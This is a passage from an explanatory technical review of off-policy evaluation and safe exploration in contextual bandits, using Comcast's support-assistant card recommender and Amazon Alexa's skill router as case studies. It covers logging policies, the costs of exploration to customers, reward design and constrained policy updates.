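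Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a theoretical basis for this kind of design. They show that uniform choice minimises the worst-case error if a company knows nothing about the rewards or the policies it will want to evaluate. If it knows the average reward v(x,a) of each action and has a set of candidate policies π in mind, the best logging policy for IPS is

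μ(a|x) ∝ √E[π(a|x)²] · √v(x,a),

where the average E runs over the candidates. Suppose that half the candidates would show a certain customer the internet card and half the television card, and that such customers click these cards 40% and 10% of the time. The square roots of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by a factor of two, so the logging policy should show the internet card two-thirds of the time. This gives customers a better experience than an even split and also makes the estimates more precise.

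### Estimates compared with live results

In October 2019, the team ran two deterministic models, A and B, in a two-week A/B test and compared their live click-through rates with estimates from the logs. The table gives the relative error of the self-normalised estimates, which divide by the sum of the weights. In the last two columns, the deterministic log came from the model not being evaluated.

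| Logging policy | Model A, earlier logs | Model B, earlier logs | Model A, logs from the test | Model B, logs from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | −0.89% | +0.32% | +4.75% | +1.60% |
| Segment policy | +1.48% | +3.20% | −0.30% | +0.64% |
| Deterministic | +4.15% | +15.0% | +4.15% | +12.8% |

The random and segment policies both did well, and the differences between them are probably noise. In a separate calculation with an effective sample size of about 1,300, the self-normalised estimate had a standard deviation of 0.011. If the true click-through rate were 20%, that would be a relative error of more than 5%.

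The deterministic logs are worse than they look because their errors differ between the models. Among the earlier logs, the deterministic one makes B look about 10% better relative to A than it really was, compared with an error of 1% to 2% for the other two policies. A company choosing between A and B could easily release the wrong one. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, since for model B it was higher with the deterministic log (3,662) than with the segment log (1,596).

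Plain IPS underestimated the click-through rate in every case, by 80% to 91% with random logs and 26% to 45% with segment logs. Rome and colleagues attribute this to high variance, but a more basic problem appears to be that they counted only log entries with a card, and the random policy showed far more cards than model A would have. Model A would have shown the same card in only 1,996 of the random policy's 65,582 entries. Each of these matches has a weight of 3, so the average weight is 3 × 1,996/65,582 ≈ 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimate comes out about 91% too low. More data would not fix this error, but self-normalisation does, because it divides by an estimate of how many cards the new model would show.

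The segment policy was no more sample-efficient than the random policy. When the team drew samples of 10,000 cards from the earlier logs, the random policy gave effective sample sizes of 304 for model A and 664 for model B, while the segment policy gave 248 and 390. This suggests that the segment policy's main advantage was being less unpleasant for customers.

### Why the errors did not disappear

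In another test, the team fixed one model and checked whether the estimate of its click-through rate approached the live rate as the logs grew. With segment logs, the error fell below 5%. With random logs, the estimate settled about 10% too low, and with epsilon-greedy logs it was far too high. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the random and segment estimates had already levelled off at an effective sample size of about 1,000.

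Rome and colleagues suspect that the test data from the epsilon-greedy logs resembled the training data too closely. They had trained the model entirely on earlier logs from the same kind of policy, so the estimate may have been optimistic, as a score on training data is. They also clipped the largest weights, which can add bias.

Clipping could plausibly cause an overestimate here. Suppose the new model agrees with the old one on half of the cards it would show. If customers click 30% of the cards the models agree on and 10% of the rest, the new model's true click-through rate is 20%. With ε = 0.05 and three actions, an entry where the models disagree has a weight of 60. Clipping that weight to 10 would make those entries count for a sixth of what they should and raise the estimate to about 27%. A deterministic log contains none of those entries, so the estimate would be 30%. Their absence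 might explain why all four deterministic estimates in the table were too high.

Clipping cannot explain the error with random logs, because every propensity in them was one third. The team suggests two other causes. Business rules sometimes overrode the policy's choice, which made the recorded propensities wrong, and the random logs went back further because the random policy served so few customers. Old data seems the more likely cause, since the random logs in the October test gave errors of less than 1% before the test, presumably with similar rules in place.

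These explanations are conjecture. The team clipped weights, some rules overrode choices, and the random logs were older, but the paper includes no test of how much each contributed.

Other faults in the logs were easier to confirm. When the team launched the random policy, one action appeared three times as often as the others, which revealed an error in how the system logged sessions. Some customers also saw two notifications at once, which the existing logs did not show. The team found out only when a researcher opened the assistant to fix a problem with their own service. Checking the frequency of each action, as Microsoft did, would not necessarily catch duplicate notifications.

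### What exploration cost customers

In late 2019, Comcast ran all four policies side by side for two weeks with about 700,000 users. The system used account numbers to assign each customer to a policy at random, and kept them on that policy.

| Policy | Share of traffic | Abandonment rate relative to production |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 60% | – |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25% | +5.19% |
| Segment policy | 10% | +31.2% |
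| Uniformly random | 5% | +56.2% |

Comcast did not publish the actual abandonment rates. If 20% of customers abandoned the assistant under the production policy, about 31% abandoned it under random choice and 26% under the segment policy. At those rates, and assuming one visit per user, the three exploring policies would have caused about 10,000 extra abandonments in two weeks. Whatever the true rate, overall abandonment was about 7% higher than if everyone had been on the production policy. More than four-fifths of the increase came from the 15% of traffic on the random and segment policies.

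These effects are large, and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. They also show how much Microsoft's reassurance depends on cautious exploration. Still, an abandoned session is a fairly mild harm, since some of these customers would have got help elsewhere and others may not have needed any.

If the epsilon-greedy policy chose at random 5% of the time and otherwise matched production, it should have raised abandonment by about 5% of 56.2%, or 2.8%, but the measured increase was nearly twice that. Perhaps the epsilon-greedy group was running a different version of the production model.

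Rome and colleagues conclude that the segment policy best balances accurate estimates and business value. That seems right for collecting data, but it makes the random policy harder to justify. They trained models on segment data and tested them on random data. Adding random data to the training set did not help. They could probably have tested on a held-out group of segment-policy customers instead, at a little over half the cost per customer.

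A company could also limit the losses from exploration in advance. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) designs logging policies whose expected reward is at least a fixed share of the production policy's. If Comcast had allowed overall abandonment to rise by at most 2%, it could have put 3.6% of customers on random choice or 6.4% on the segment policy, with everyone else on the production policy.

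Comcast settled its traffic split by trial and error. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) treats choosing the split as a budgeting problem. Each observation uses up an amount of the budget that depends on which policy logs it, and the algorithm repeatedly takes the next observation from whichever policy most reduces the worst estimate's variance per unit of budget. For Comcast, that amount could be the extra abandonment each policy causes.

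### Who should bear the cost

A better model can benefit everyone who uses the assistant later, but the customers in the exploring groups bear the risks of the exploration used to improve it. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discuss this kind of problem in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, a workshop paper on systems that automatically experiment on people. Their talk set out three principles: respecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing that risk fairly.

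Comcast's assignment was fair in that every account had the same chance of landing in the random group, but customers stayed in their group, so the same people kept getting the worse service. The system also used the account number to seed the random choice of card. If nothing else went into the seed, a customer in the random group with a broken internet connection could have got the television card on every visit.

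Reassigning customers every month would spread the burden of random actions across more people. Over a year, about 46% of customers would spend at least one month in a 5% random group, instead of 5% spending the whole year there. The drawback is that the same customer could then appear in both the training and test data. Comcast trained and tested on logs from different policies, and its fixed groups prevented this overlap.

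Even when every customer has an equal chance of assignment, the harm can be unequal, because a customer with a fault loses more from a missing card than someone who came to ask about a bill. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) points out that it is unclear in advance how an ordinary learning algorithm will divide the losses from exploration between groups. Comcast found a related problem with the channels customers used to reach the assistant, such as the website, phone apps or text messages. Faults were rare among users of some channels, but the exploring policies did not account for the channel and filled the training data with cards that these users did not want. The models improved once they took the channel into account.

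In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that current users bear for the benefit of future ones. A company can avoid this burden by always choosing the action that looks best. They prove that this greedy approach learns almost as well as any other if rewards depend linearly on the context and users' contexts vary enough. This would not have solved Comcast's problem, because the proof is about learning good actions and Comcast also needed to evaluate new policies before release. Its deterministic logs were poorly suited to that.

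Autonomy raises the question of consent. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* notes that research institutions must review experiments on people, including their consent procedures, while companies do not have to meet the same standards. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which studies automated responses to abuse on social networks, argues against asking every user for consent because people might behave differently if they knew about the study, and those who agreed to take part might not be typical. The study relied on the companies' consent instead.

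There is also a case for testing without consent. In a post for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Michelle Meyer criticises what she calls the "A/B illusion", the tendency to see experiments as risky while overlooking the risk when a company imposes an untested change on everyone. She and Christopher Chabris argue that an experiment can be the more ethical choice. Their argument is a good defence of the test between models A and B, since nobody knew which was better, but a weak one of random cards, which Comcast expected to do worst.

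Telling customers about the experiments would be easier than asking each one for permission. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency more than any other aspect of social-media experiments, including their purpose and impact. A support assistant could tell customers that it sometimes varies its suggestions and let them turn this off, though those who opt out might differ from the rest.

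### When doing nothing is an option

Most bandits for news or search must show something. Comcast's could show nothing, and this made the reward difficult to design. Abandonment was too noisy to use alone, because customers leave for many reasons that have nothing to do with a card. Clicks alone gave the model no reason ever to choose "no card". The team combined the two:

| What happened | Reward |
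|---|---|
| The customer abandoned the session | −0.25 |
| The customer clicked the card | 1 |
| The customer stayed but did not click the card | −0.9 |
| No card, and the customer started troubleshooting anyway | −1 |
| No card, and the customer did not start troubleshooting | 0 |

Many of the reward functions the team tried led the model to show almost nothing. The final one illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a share p of the customers who stay in the session want to troubleshoot their internet connection. They will click the internet card if they see it and start troubleshooting on their own if they don't. Showing the card earns p − 0.9(1 − p) = 1.9p − 0.9 on average, while showing nothing earns −p, so the card is better only if p is above 0.9/2.9, or about 31%. At p = 20%, the card earns −0.52 and "no card" earns −0.20. Since most customers come for other reasons, a model can maximise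 this reward by rarely showing a card.

The reward also gives a smaller penalty when an irrelevant card drives a customer away (0.25) than when the customer ignores the card and types a question (0.9), even though the second outcome is surely better for both the customer and Comcast. The team chose these penalties by trial and error.

### Adjusting the model after training

Instead of searching for a perfect reward, the team corrected the trained model. They called this Post-Hoc Reward Distribution Hacking, and the number they added a "fudge factor". It works as follows:

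1. Train a model to predict the reward of each action.
2. Add a constant γ to the predicted reward of "no card", and repeat this for many values of γ.
3. For each value, use the logs to estimate the click-through rate and the share of sessions with a card.
4. Plot the two against each other and pick the best compromise by eye.
5. Try small adjustments to all three actions around that point.

In the example above, a γ of −0.35 lowers the value of "no card" from −0.20 to −0.55, so the model now shows the internet card. The threshold for showing that card drops from 31% to about 19%. For a model that predicts rewards, applying γ has nearly the same effect as lowering the reward for "no card" before training, but the team can compare hundreds of settings without retraining.

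They tested the procedure on models trained in three ways. The direct method predicts rewards without importance weights, the IPS method gives rare actions more weight when fitting the predictions, and policy gradient adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The table shows the models' click-through rates before the correction, relative to that of the random policy whose logs the team used for testing.

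| Training method | Click-through rate | Sessions with internet card | Sessions with television card | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | +101% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 667 |
| IPS | +60% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 555 |
| Policy gradient | +72% | 0.4% | 0% | 14 |

The policy-gradient model was useless in this form, since it showed a card in fewer than one session in 200. Its click-through rate means little with an effective sample size of 14. (The paper's text says it had the highest click-through rate, but its own table gives that place to the direct method.)

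The correction made the policy-gradient model a realistic candidate. It performed about as well as the direct method when both showed cards often, and both clearly beat the IPS method across the useful range. Rome and colleagues say that the procedure ended large swings in performance between versions and let them keep reducing abandonment. However, they withheld the abandonment figures, and their comparison of the three methods relies on estimates from logs, so it is unclear how much the correction helped live customers.

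The team also tried to keep each new model close to the last. When they added a feature, they froze the model's existing weights and limited the size of the new ones. This is easy to do and probably prevents many accidents, but it only limits changes in predicted rewards. If two actions are nearly tied, even a small change can switch the card a customer sees. The channel feature adds the same amount to an action's score for everyone on that channel, before the final scaling, so it could switch the card for many of them at once.

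## Amazon Alexa: mixing a learning policy with a copy of the current one

Engineers at Amazon limited changes in the choices a new model made, whereas Comcast limited changes in the rewards it predicted. Amazon's router for Alexa, which Kachuee and colleagues described in 2022, combined a model that copied the current router with one that learned from users' satisfaction. For each intent, it randomly assigned enough requests to the copy to keep most choices the same.

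This router predates Alexa+, in which language models handle requests. According to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), Amazon has been moving that work from Anthropic's Claude to its own models to cut costs.

### Two ways an update can hurt users

Kachuee and colleagues name two risks of training a router only to maximise its average reward. One is that the average can improve while the router gets worse at handling rare requests. If people ask for music a thousand times as often as they ask for theatre times, a gain of 0.1 percentage points on music cancels out a fall from 100% to zero on theatre times.

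The other risk is that a new policy may try alternatives too aggressively. Because the router learns in batches, users would keep getting the bad results until the next update. If a router handles 40 million requests a week and a bad update spoils 1% of them, users have about 57,000 bad experiences if the next update comes after a day, and 400,000 if it comes after a week.

Amazon could react faster in the part of Alexa that rewrites unclear requests. In *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Liu, Guo and colleagues describe a bandit that chooses whether to keep the user's own words, use one of several proposed rewrites or ask the user a question. It uses Thompson sampling and updates its counts of successes and failures from the last two turns of the conversation. If Alexa has learned to turn "play Fearless" into "play Fearless by Taylor Swift" and another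 artist releases a hit called "Fearless", the bandit can drop the old rewrite without waiting the hours or days it takes engineers to update the rewriting models. The skill router had no such quick correction in the 2022 design, so it relied on keeping each update small.

### Measuring how much a policy changes

The replication rate measures how closely a new policy π follows the current policy μ:

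R(x) = 1 − ½ · Σₐ |π(a|x) − μ(a|x)|.

The sum is the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the current router gives music 0.9 and video 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the L1 distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the replication rate is 0.7. Adding the probability that the two policies share, 0.6 for music and 0.1 for video, also gives 0.7.

The replication rate differs from the chance that a user gets the same skill as before. If the two policies draw independently, they pick the same skill only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Even the unchanged router would pick the same skill in two independent draws only 82% of the time, although its replication rate is 100%.

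If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the definition limits the fall in average satisfaction to 1 − R. In the example, the new policy moves 0.3 of the probability from music to video, so satisfaction falls by 0.3 in the worst case, where music always satisfies users and video never does. At a replication rate of 99%, satisfaction can fall by at most one percentage point. The confidence bounds in the Safe Exploration Algorithm need a great deal of reward data to rule out a loss that small, whereas this limit needs none.

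### The copy, the learner and the switch

The two models take the same inputs and use the same kind of neural network. The network reads a list of candidates, each pairing an interpretation with a skill, in order of the system's confidence in the interpretation. It reads the list in both directions, so each candidate's score can depend on the other candidates, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

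The engineers trained the copy, which they call the replication policy, to predict the action in the log. Its loss for each request is −ln π(a|x), the standard loss for a classifier. The loss doesn't use rewards, so the copy also learns the current router's mistakes. With enough data, it learns the router's probabilities too, because if the router chooses music 90% of the time, predicting 0.9 gives the lowest average loss. The team tried more elaborate ways of matching the probabilities but found this one very stable and accurate.

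A fresh copy is less exact than the old router itself, but it saves the system from running a growing series of old routers.

The learning policy is trained on the same kind of log with inverse propensity scoring (IPS). Kachuee and colleagues chose plain IPS for simplicity and note that a doubly robust estimator could replace it.

To set the switch, the engineers measure how often the learning model replicates the current router on data held back from training. They do this separately for each intent. If k is that rate and t is the target, the share of requests that goes to the copy is

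s = (t − k) / (1 − k),

or zero if the learning model already meets the target. This follows from assuming that the copy is perfect, so that the total replication rate is s + (1 − s) · k, and setting that equal to t. If the learning model replicates 80% of choices and the target is 99%, the copy gets (0.99 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 95% of requests.

| Learning model's replication rate | Share sent to the copy, 90% target | Share sent to the copy, 99% target |
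|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

When a live request arrives, the router looks up the share for its most likely intent and draws a random number to decide which model handles it.

The switch reduces the effect of both good and bad changes. Suppose the current router satisfies 70% of users on some intent and the copy handles 95% of requests. Overall satisfaction would rise to 70.5% if the learning model satisfied 80% of users on its own, and fall to 69% if it satisfied 50%.

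Improvements therefore arrive slowly. Each time the engineers retrain the copy, it learns the small amount of new behaviour that the switch let through, so the next router can change a little more. Kachuee and colleagues compare this to a moving average. With a 99% target and perfect copies, a learning model that would change 20% of an intent's choices needs about 20 rounds of retraining to take over completely. A harmful change would take over at the same pace if nobody noticed it, although the team would have many weeks to catch it.

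Real copies are imperfect. If the copy replicates only 98% of choices, the total in the earlier example is about

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 97.1%,

well short of 99%. (It can be slightly higher if the two models' deviations partly cancel out.) Sending every request to the copy would still give only 98%. The shortfall also appeared in practice: in a later live test with a 99% target, Kachuee and Lee measured a replication rate of 98.13%.

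### What a random switch means for users and for the log

Random switching applies the learning policy to a small share of everyone's requests. If the policy and the copy disagree about "play Despicable Me" and the copy handles 95% of requests, a family that makes that request every day gets the unfamiliar choice about once every three weeks. That is less disruptive than a permanent change, but it can look like a random fault. Microsoft's bot avoided this by seeding its random draws with the customer's ID and question. Kachuee and colleagues do not describe a similar measure for Alexa.

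The switch has a benefit for learning, because it collects evidence exactly where the models disagree. Suppose the copy gives video a probability of 0.02 and the learning model gives it 0.98. The propensity of video under the combined policy is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068,

more than three times what it was before. When the next round of training evaluates "always video", each video request has a weight of about 15 instead of 50, so the estimate is much less noisy.

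The noise falls only if the log records the combined propensity. If it recorded the propensity of the model that handled each request, IPS would still be unbiased, but video requests handled by the copy would keep their weight of 50, and the estimate would be almost as noisy as before.

### From one version to the next

The full update cycle has six steps:

1. The current router serves users and logs its choices.
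2. The engineers train a new learning model on part of the log and, less often, a new copy.
3. They use another part of the log to compute the switch's setting for each intent.
4. They estimate how the combined policy would behave and compare the results with the guard-rails.
5. If the policy passes, the system deploys it automatically. If it fails, the release stops and a person investigates.
6. After deployment, the team measures the actual replication rate and user satisfaction.

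Kachuee and colleagues give the example of updating the learning model every day and the copy every week. The copy keeps the router's behaviour steady for a week at a time, while the learning model can respond to new data.

Before each release, the team computes these measures for every combination of domain and intent:

| Measure | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Replication rate, for satisfied and dissatisfied users separately | Changes to requests that already worked |
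| Average L1 distance | The overall size of the change |
| Standard deviation of the L1 distance | Large changes concentrated in a few requests |
| Expected reward, estimated with IPS | A predicted fall in satisfaction |
| Average importance weight | Faulty propensities or missing support, if it is far from 1 |
| Rate of choosing something other than the top-scoring candidate, for satisfied and dissatisfied users separately | Too much random exploration |

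Splitting the replication rate by satisfaction is a sensible refinement. A new router that changes 5% of failed requests and 0.1% of successful ones is probably fixing mistakes. If those figures were reversed, it would probably be breaking requests that used to work, even if few requests changed overall.

The standard deviation distinguishes between updates that have the same average L1 distance. If the distance is 0.04 on every request, the standard deviation is zero, and few users will notice anything. If the router completely reverses its choice on 2% of requests and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is still 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.28.

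Experts set the guard-rails on these measures, paying particular attention to business-critical requests. The paper does not give the thresholds, so it is hard to judge how strict they were. The engineers also consider checks after deployment essential, because clipped weights can bias the reward estimate and poor coverage in the log can make it noisy.

Working intent by intent protects rare intents much better than one overall average would, but it does less for rare requests within a common intent. Suppose an intent receives a million requests a day and the learning model makes the same choice as the current policy on 99.9% of them. The switch then sends nothing to the copy, and the 1,000 requests handled differently could all be the same phrase, which now fails every time. In *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, Ahuja, Kachuee and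 colleagues (2023) acknowledge that such guard-rails only cover coarse groups of requests that engineers defined in advance.

### Four weekly updates with 6 million customers

Amazon ran an A/B test of the design with about 6 million customers. The control group kept a router similar to the relabelling method of Park and colleagues, which learns from rephrased requests. The treatment group got four versions of the hybrid router, one a week. The first learned from the old router's logs, and the later ones learned from the treatment group's own traffic. The target was a replication rate of at least 90% for each intent.

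The hybrid router earned more reward than the control, and the gain generally grew from week to week. It was at most about 1.2%, but Kachuee and colleagues consider 1% a significant improvement in a system that engineers have already optimised heavily. If the reward were the share of satisfied requests, a 1% gain would mean roughly 370,000 more satisfied requests out of 40 million.

Each reported value averages about 40 million utterances from one week. The team calculated 95% confidence intervals from only eight resamples of the data. If they used the lowest and highest of the eight results as the limits, for example, the interval would cover about 78% of further resamples instead of 95%. With so much data, chance probably does not explain the overall gain, but small differences between weeks are less certain.

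The next table gives the offline results for the four versions. Replication and L1 distance compare each version with the original router.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 93.37% | 93.41% | 93.88% | 93.75% |
| Replication rate | 98.06% | 98.01% | 97.75% | 97.71% |
| Average L1 distance | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Choices other than the top-scoring one | 0.26% | 0.28% | 0.14% | 0.13% |

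Version 4 did worse than version 3 with live users, as the offline estimate had predicted. The team deployed it anyway because the predicted decline was within the guard-rail's tolerance. Some tolerance is reasonable, since a noisy estimate would otherwise block many harmless updates. But if the guard-rail compares each version only with the previous one, ten declines of 0.13 points would add up to 1.3 points without any failing the check.

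Random exploration halved between the second and third versions, perhaps because the model became more confident. Fewer users therefore get a choice that the router ranks below its top one. But a log of 40 million requests then contains about 52,000 such choices instead of more than 100,000, which leaves less evidence about thousands of skills.

The test also never updated the copy, which is part of the design, because Amazon could not get enough testing slots. The copy imitated the original router for all four weeks. The gains therefore came from new learning models held close to a fixed starting point, not from the full cycle, in which the copy gradually absorbs what those models learn.

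### How well offline estimates predicted live results

Amazon wanted offline evaluation to replace most A/B tests, so its accuracy matters. Kachuee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the estimated and live rewards. They do not state how many points they calculated it from, but it was probably four, one for each version, because the range of estimates on their chart matches the four values in the table.

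Four points are too few to establish much. Even if the estimates had no relation to the live results, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 11% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.5 to almost 1. The correct prediction about version 4 is encouraging, but a random guess about the direction of that change would have had a 50% chance of being right.

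The estimates were also consistently too high. Live rewards lay between about 0.922 and 0.928, while the estimates lay between 0.934 and 0.939. This gap of about 0.01 is twice the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. An engineer who compared version 4's estimate of 0.9375 with version 3's live reward would have expected an improvement of about 0.01, but the live reward fell. The estimates are useful only for comparing policies with each other, and only if the error is about the same for each.

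The cause of the gap is unclear. Weight clipping and missing support are unlikely causes, because both lower IPS estimates when rewards are positive. A small error in the propensities could explain it, since an average importance weight of 1.012 instead of 1 would be enough to produce the whole gap. The team checked that average before each release but did not publish it.

### The policy that Amazon never tested live

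The A/B test compared the hybrid router with the old one. No test group had the learning model handle every request, so nobody knows how much harm the switch prevented or how much improvement it held back. The paper also gives no offline reward estimate for the unmixed learning models.

The paper reports that every version of the learning model, used alone, would have copied the original router's choice at least 96% of the time. The hybrid routers copied it about 98% of the time, so on average the switch changed the replication rate by no more than about two percentage points. With a 90% target, the switch acted only on intents where the learning model departed unusually far from the original router. For most traffic, the live test therefore effectively tested the learning model by itself.

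This makes the missing comparison more important. An unrestricted update could have done the most harm, or the most good, on the intents where the switch acted, and overall averages show little about those intents. Amazon could have tested the effect by giving the unmixed model to a small third group and comparing results on those intents, though that would have exposed some customers to the risk the design was meant to avoid.

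It is a little surprising that a model trained only to maximise reward stayed so close to the old router. One likely reason is that the log contained few alternatives. As Sachdeva and colleagues showed, IPS gives untried actions a reward of zero, so if satisfaction counts as 1, training tends to favour the old router's choices. A log with more exploration, or a different reward scale, could produce a learning model that departs much further from the old router, which would make the switch more important.

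### An earlier test, and what changed for users

An earlier A/B test ran for 49 days, with seven updates to the learning model and two to the copy. Kachuee and colleagues report consistent and statistically significant improvements over the relabelling router. They put the results in an appendix because technical problems had disrupted the update schedule.

This is the paper's only live evidence on updating the copy. It suggests that the router can keep improving after the copy is updated, but it covers only two updates, and seven learning models in 49 days is an average of one a week. Neither test tried the daily updates that the paper gives as its example.

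The appendix also lists requests that the two routers handled differently:

| Request | Old router | Hybrid router | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" | Shopping | Question answering | Hybrid |
| "show me wildlife photography" | Shopping | Photo gallery | Hybrid |
| "give me n. b. c. news" | Question answering | News briefing | Hybrid |
| "get some cheeto puffs" | Question answering | Shopping | Hybrid |
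| "set up [device name]" | Bluetooth pairing | Home-automation setup | Hybrid |
| "what is the best song in the world" | Question answering | Music search | Old |
| "play announcement" | Announcements | Messages | Old |

These are illustrations, so the five wins and two losses can't be used to estimate the true ratio. But the router learned more than a general preference for one skill, since it moved the question about seasoning out of shopping and the request for Cheeto puffs into shopping.

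The paper does not explain the losses. The loss on the question about the best song may come from the reward. Someone who asks that question and hears a song might let it play, and half a minute of uninterrupted music is a common sign of success. The satisfaction model could then score the mistake as a good answer, and further training would reinforce it. A limit on replication would slow this but not correct it, because the replication rate measures only how much the router has changed.

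## Amazon Alexa: a separate limit on change for each domain

For each intent, the hybrid router used the same factor to hold back every change its learning model proposed, however valuable the change was. In a follow-up, Kachuee and Lee removed the copy and the random switch. They trained a single model to maximize reward while keeping its replication rate, the overlap between the new and current policies' probabilities, within a range that experts set for each domain.

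### Objections to the random switch

Their first objection is that the learning model trains as if there were no limit. Suppose an intent receives 1,000 requests a day and the learning model would change 200 of them. Twenty of these changes each raise the chance of satisfying the user by 0.5, and the other 180 each raise it by 0.02. With a 99% target, the switch lets through 5% of the 200 changes, on average one valuable change and nine others. These satisfy 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.68 more users a day. A model trained with the limit could use all ten changes on valuable ones, which would satisfy 5 more users a day instead of 0.68.

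Kachuee and Lee also argue that the switch may be too coarse to protect small segments of traffic, since every request with the same intent gets the same random treatment. Their last objection is that engineers have to train, check and run a second network, whose errors use up part of the change they meant to allow.

Two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, cannot meet separate requirements for each domain, as Kachuee and Lee note in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration*, a workshop version of the same work.

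### A range for each domain

The new model maximises the inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate of its reward, subject to

minₖ ≤ R(x) ≤ maxₖ

for every request x in domain k, where R(x) is the replication rate. Kachuee and Lee wrote three sets of limits:

| Domain | Global set | Critical set | Explore set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
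| Music | 99–100% | 98–100% | 90–97% |
| Knowledge | 99–100% | 98–100% | 80–95% |
| All others | 99–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |

The minimum limits how far one update can lower average satisfaction. Under the explore set, the limit is one percentage point for shopping, ten for music and twenty for knowledge.

Separate limits make sense because mistakes matter more in some domains than in others. A mistaken purchase, for example, is worse than playing the wrong song. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a single limit. The researchers trained a simulated agent to cross a maze, using logs of behaviour that was careful in narrow hallways and erratic in wide rooms. Two standard methods that stayed close to the logged behaviour got stuck in the rooms. When the researchers loosened the limit, the agent hit the walls in the hallways.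 A method that let the limit vary from place to place succeeded 80% of the time.

The maximum is more unusual, because it forces the router to change. For every music request, the new policy has to move at least 3% of the probability away from the current router's choice, even if that choice is right. If the current choice satisfies 90% of users and the alternative satisfies 40%, moving 3% lowers satisfaction by 1.5 percentage points, but the log then includes evidence about alternatives.

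However, the rule counts any change, including a change towards certainty. If the current router sends "play Despicable Me" to music 90% of the time and to video 10% of the time, a new policy that always picks music has a replication rate of 90%. It meets the limits for music but has stopped exploring. This matters less if the current router picks its top choice almost every time, as Alexa's did, because the new policy then has to try something else to meet the limits.

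### A price for breaking a limit

Kachuee and Lee turn the limits into penalties. Writing π for the new policy and μ for the current one, the loss for each logged request is

−r · π(a|x)/μ(a|x) + exp(uₖ) · max(0, minₖ − R(x)) + exp(vₖ) · max(0, R(x) − maxₖ),

and training minimises its average. The first part is the IPS estimate with a minus sign. The second is above zero only if the policy changes too much, and the third only if it changes too little. The numbers uₖ and vₖ set the penalty weights, and the exponential keeps those weights positive. A shopping request with a replication rate of 95% breaks its limit by 0.04, so a weight of 10 gives a penalty of 0.4. A music request with the same rate gets no penalty.

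Calculating R(x) requires the current router's probability for every candidate, not just for the one it chose. Engineers need these probabilities only during training. The live system runs a single model.

Because a penalty enforces the limit, training can exceed it wherever the estimated gain is larger than the penalty. With a strict 99% minimum on every request, the policy could move only 1% of the probability each time, so it could never concentrate its changes on the valuable requests. At a penalty weight of 0.1, training would fully adopt the changes worth 0.5 in the earlier example, but not those worth 0.02.

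If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the estimates were exact, a weight above 1 would prevent every violation, because no change could improve the reward by more than 1. But suppose the log contains only one satisfied video user, for whom the system chose video with a propensity of 0.01. If the network can distinguish this request from all the others, raising video's probability from 0.01 to 1 improves the IPS term by 99, and only a weight of about 100 would prevent the change. Training will therefore violate the limit first where the estimated gain is highest, and some of the highest estimates are due to chance.

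### Constant weights

The simplest approach uses one constant weight for every limit. Kachuee and Lee call this the quadratic method, a name that suggests it squares each violation. They tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and chose 10 for the global set and 1,000 for the other two. Each run took between 4 and 24 hours on 32 graphics processors, so the search is a serious burden for a company that wants to update its router often.

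*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against constant weights when a model has to meet a requirement. A weight sets a trade-off between the requirement and everything else, and engineers learn only after training what replication rate it produces. In one of the paper's examples, finding a weight that removed about half of a network's parameters took seven runs. A shopping team can instead set a minimum replication rate of 99%, and anyone can check whether the router meets it.

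### The minimax method

The minimax method adjusts the weights during training. It comes from Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, who used it to make language networks obey rules about which labels can go together. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The policy's parameters move in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. The penalty weights move in the direction that raises it.

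The second step puts more pressure on the policy wherever it breaks a limit. The slope of the loss with respect to uₖ is

exp(uₖ) · (average violation of domain k's minimum),

where the average runs over all requests and counts those in other domains as zero. A violation is never negative, so this slope isn't either. Each step can therefore raise a weight or leave it alone, but cannot lower it. The weight also appears in its own slope, so the growth feeds on itself.

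If the step size is 0.1 and the average violation stays at 0.02, a weight that starts at 1 doubles after about 250 steps, reaches 10 after about 450 and passes 100 before step 500. In practice the violations shrink as the weight grows, but the weight stops growing only when they reach zero. With tens of millions of requests, the network will almost certainly keep breaking the limit on a few. Kachuee and Lee saw the weight rise throughout the first 3,000 steps, on a chart whose scale runs up to 10¹¹. They think this growth is why the method is so sensitive to its settings.

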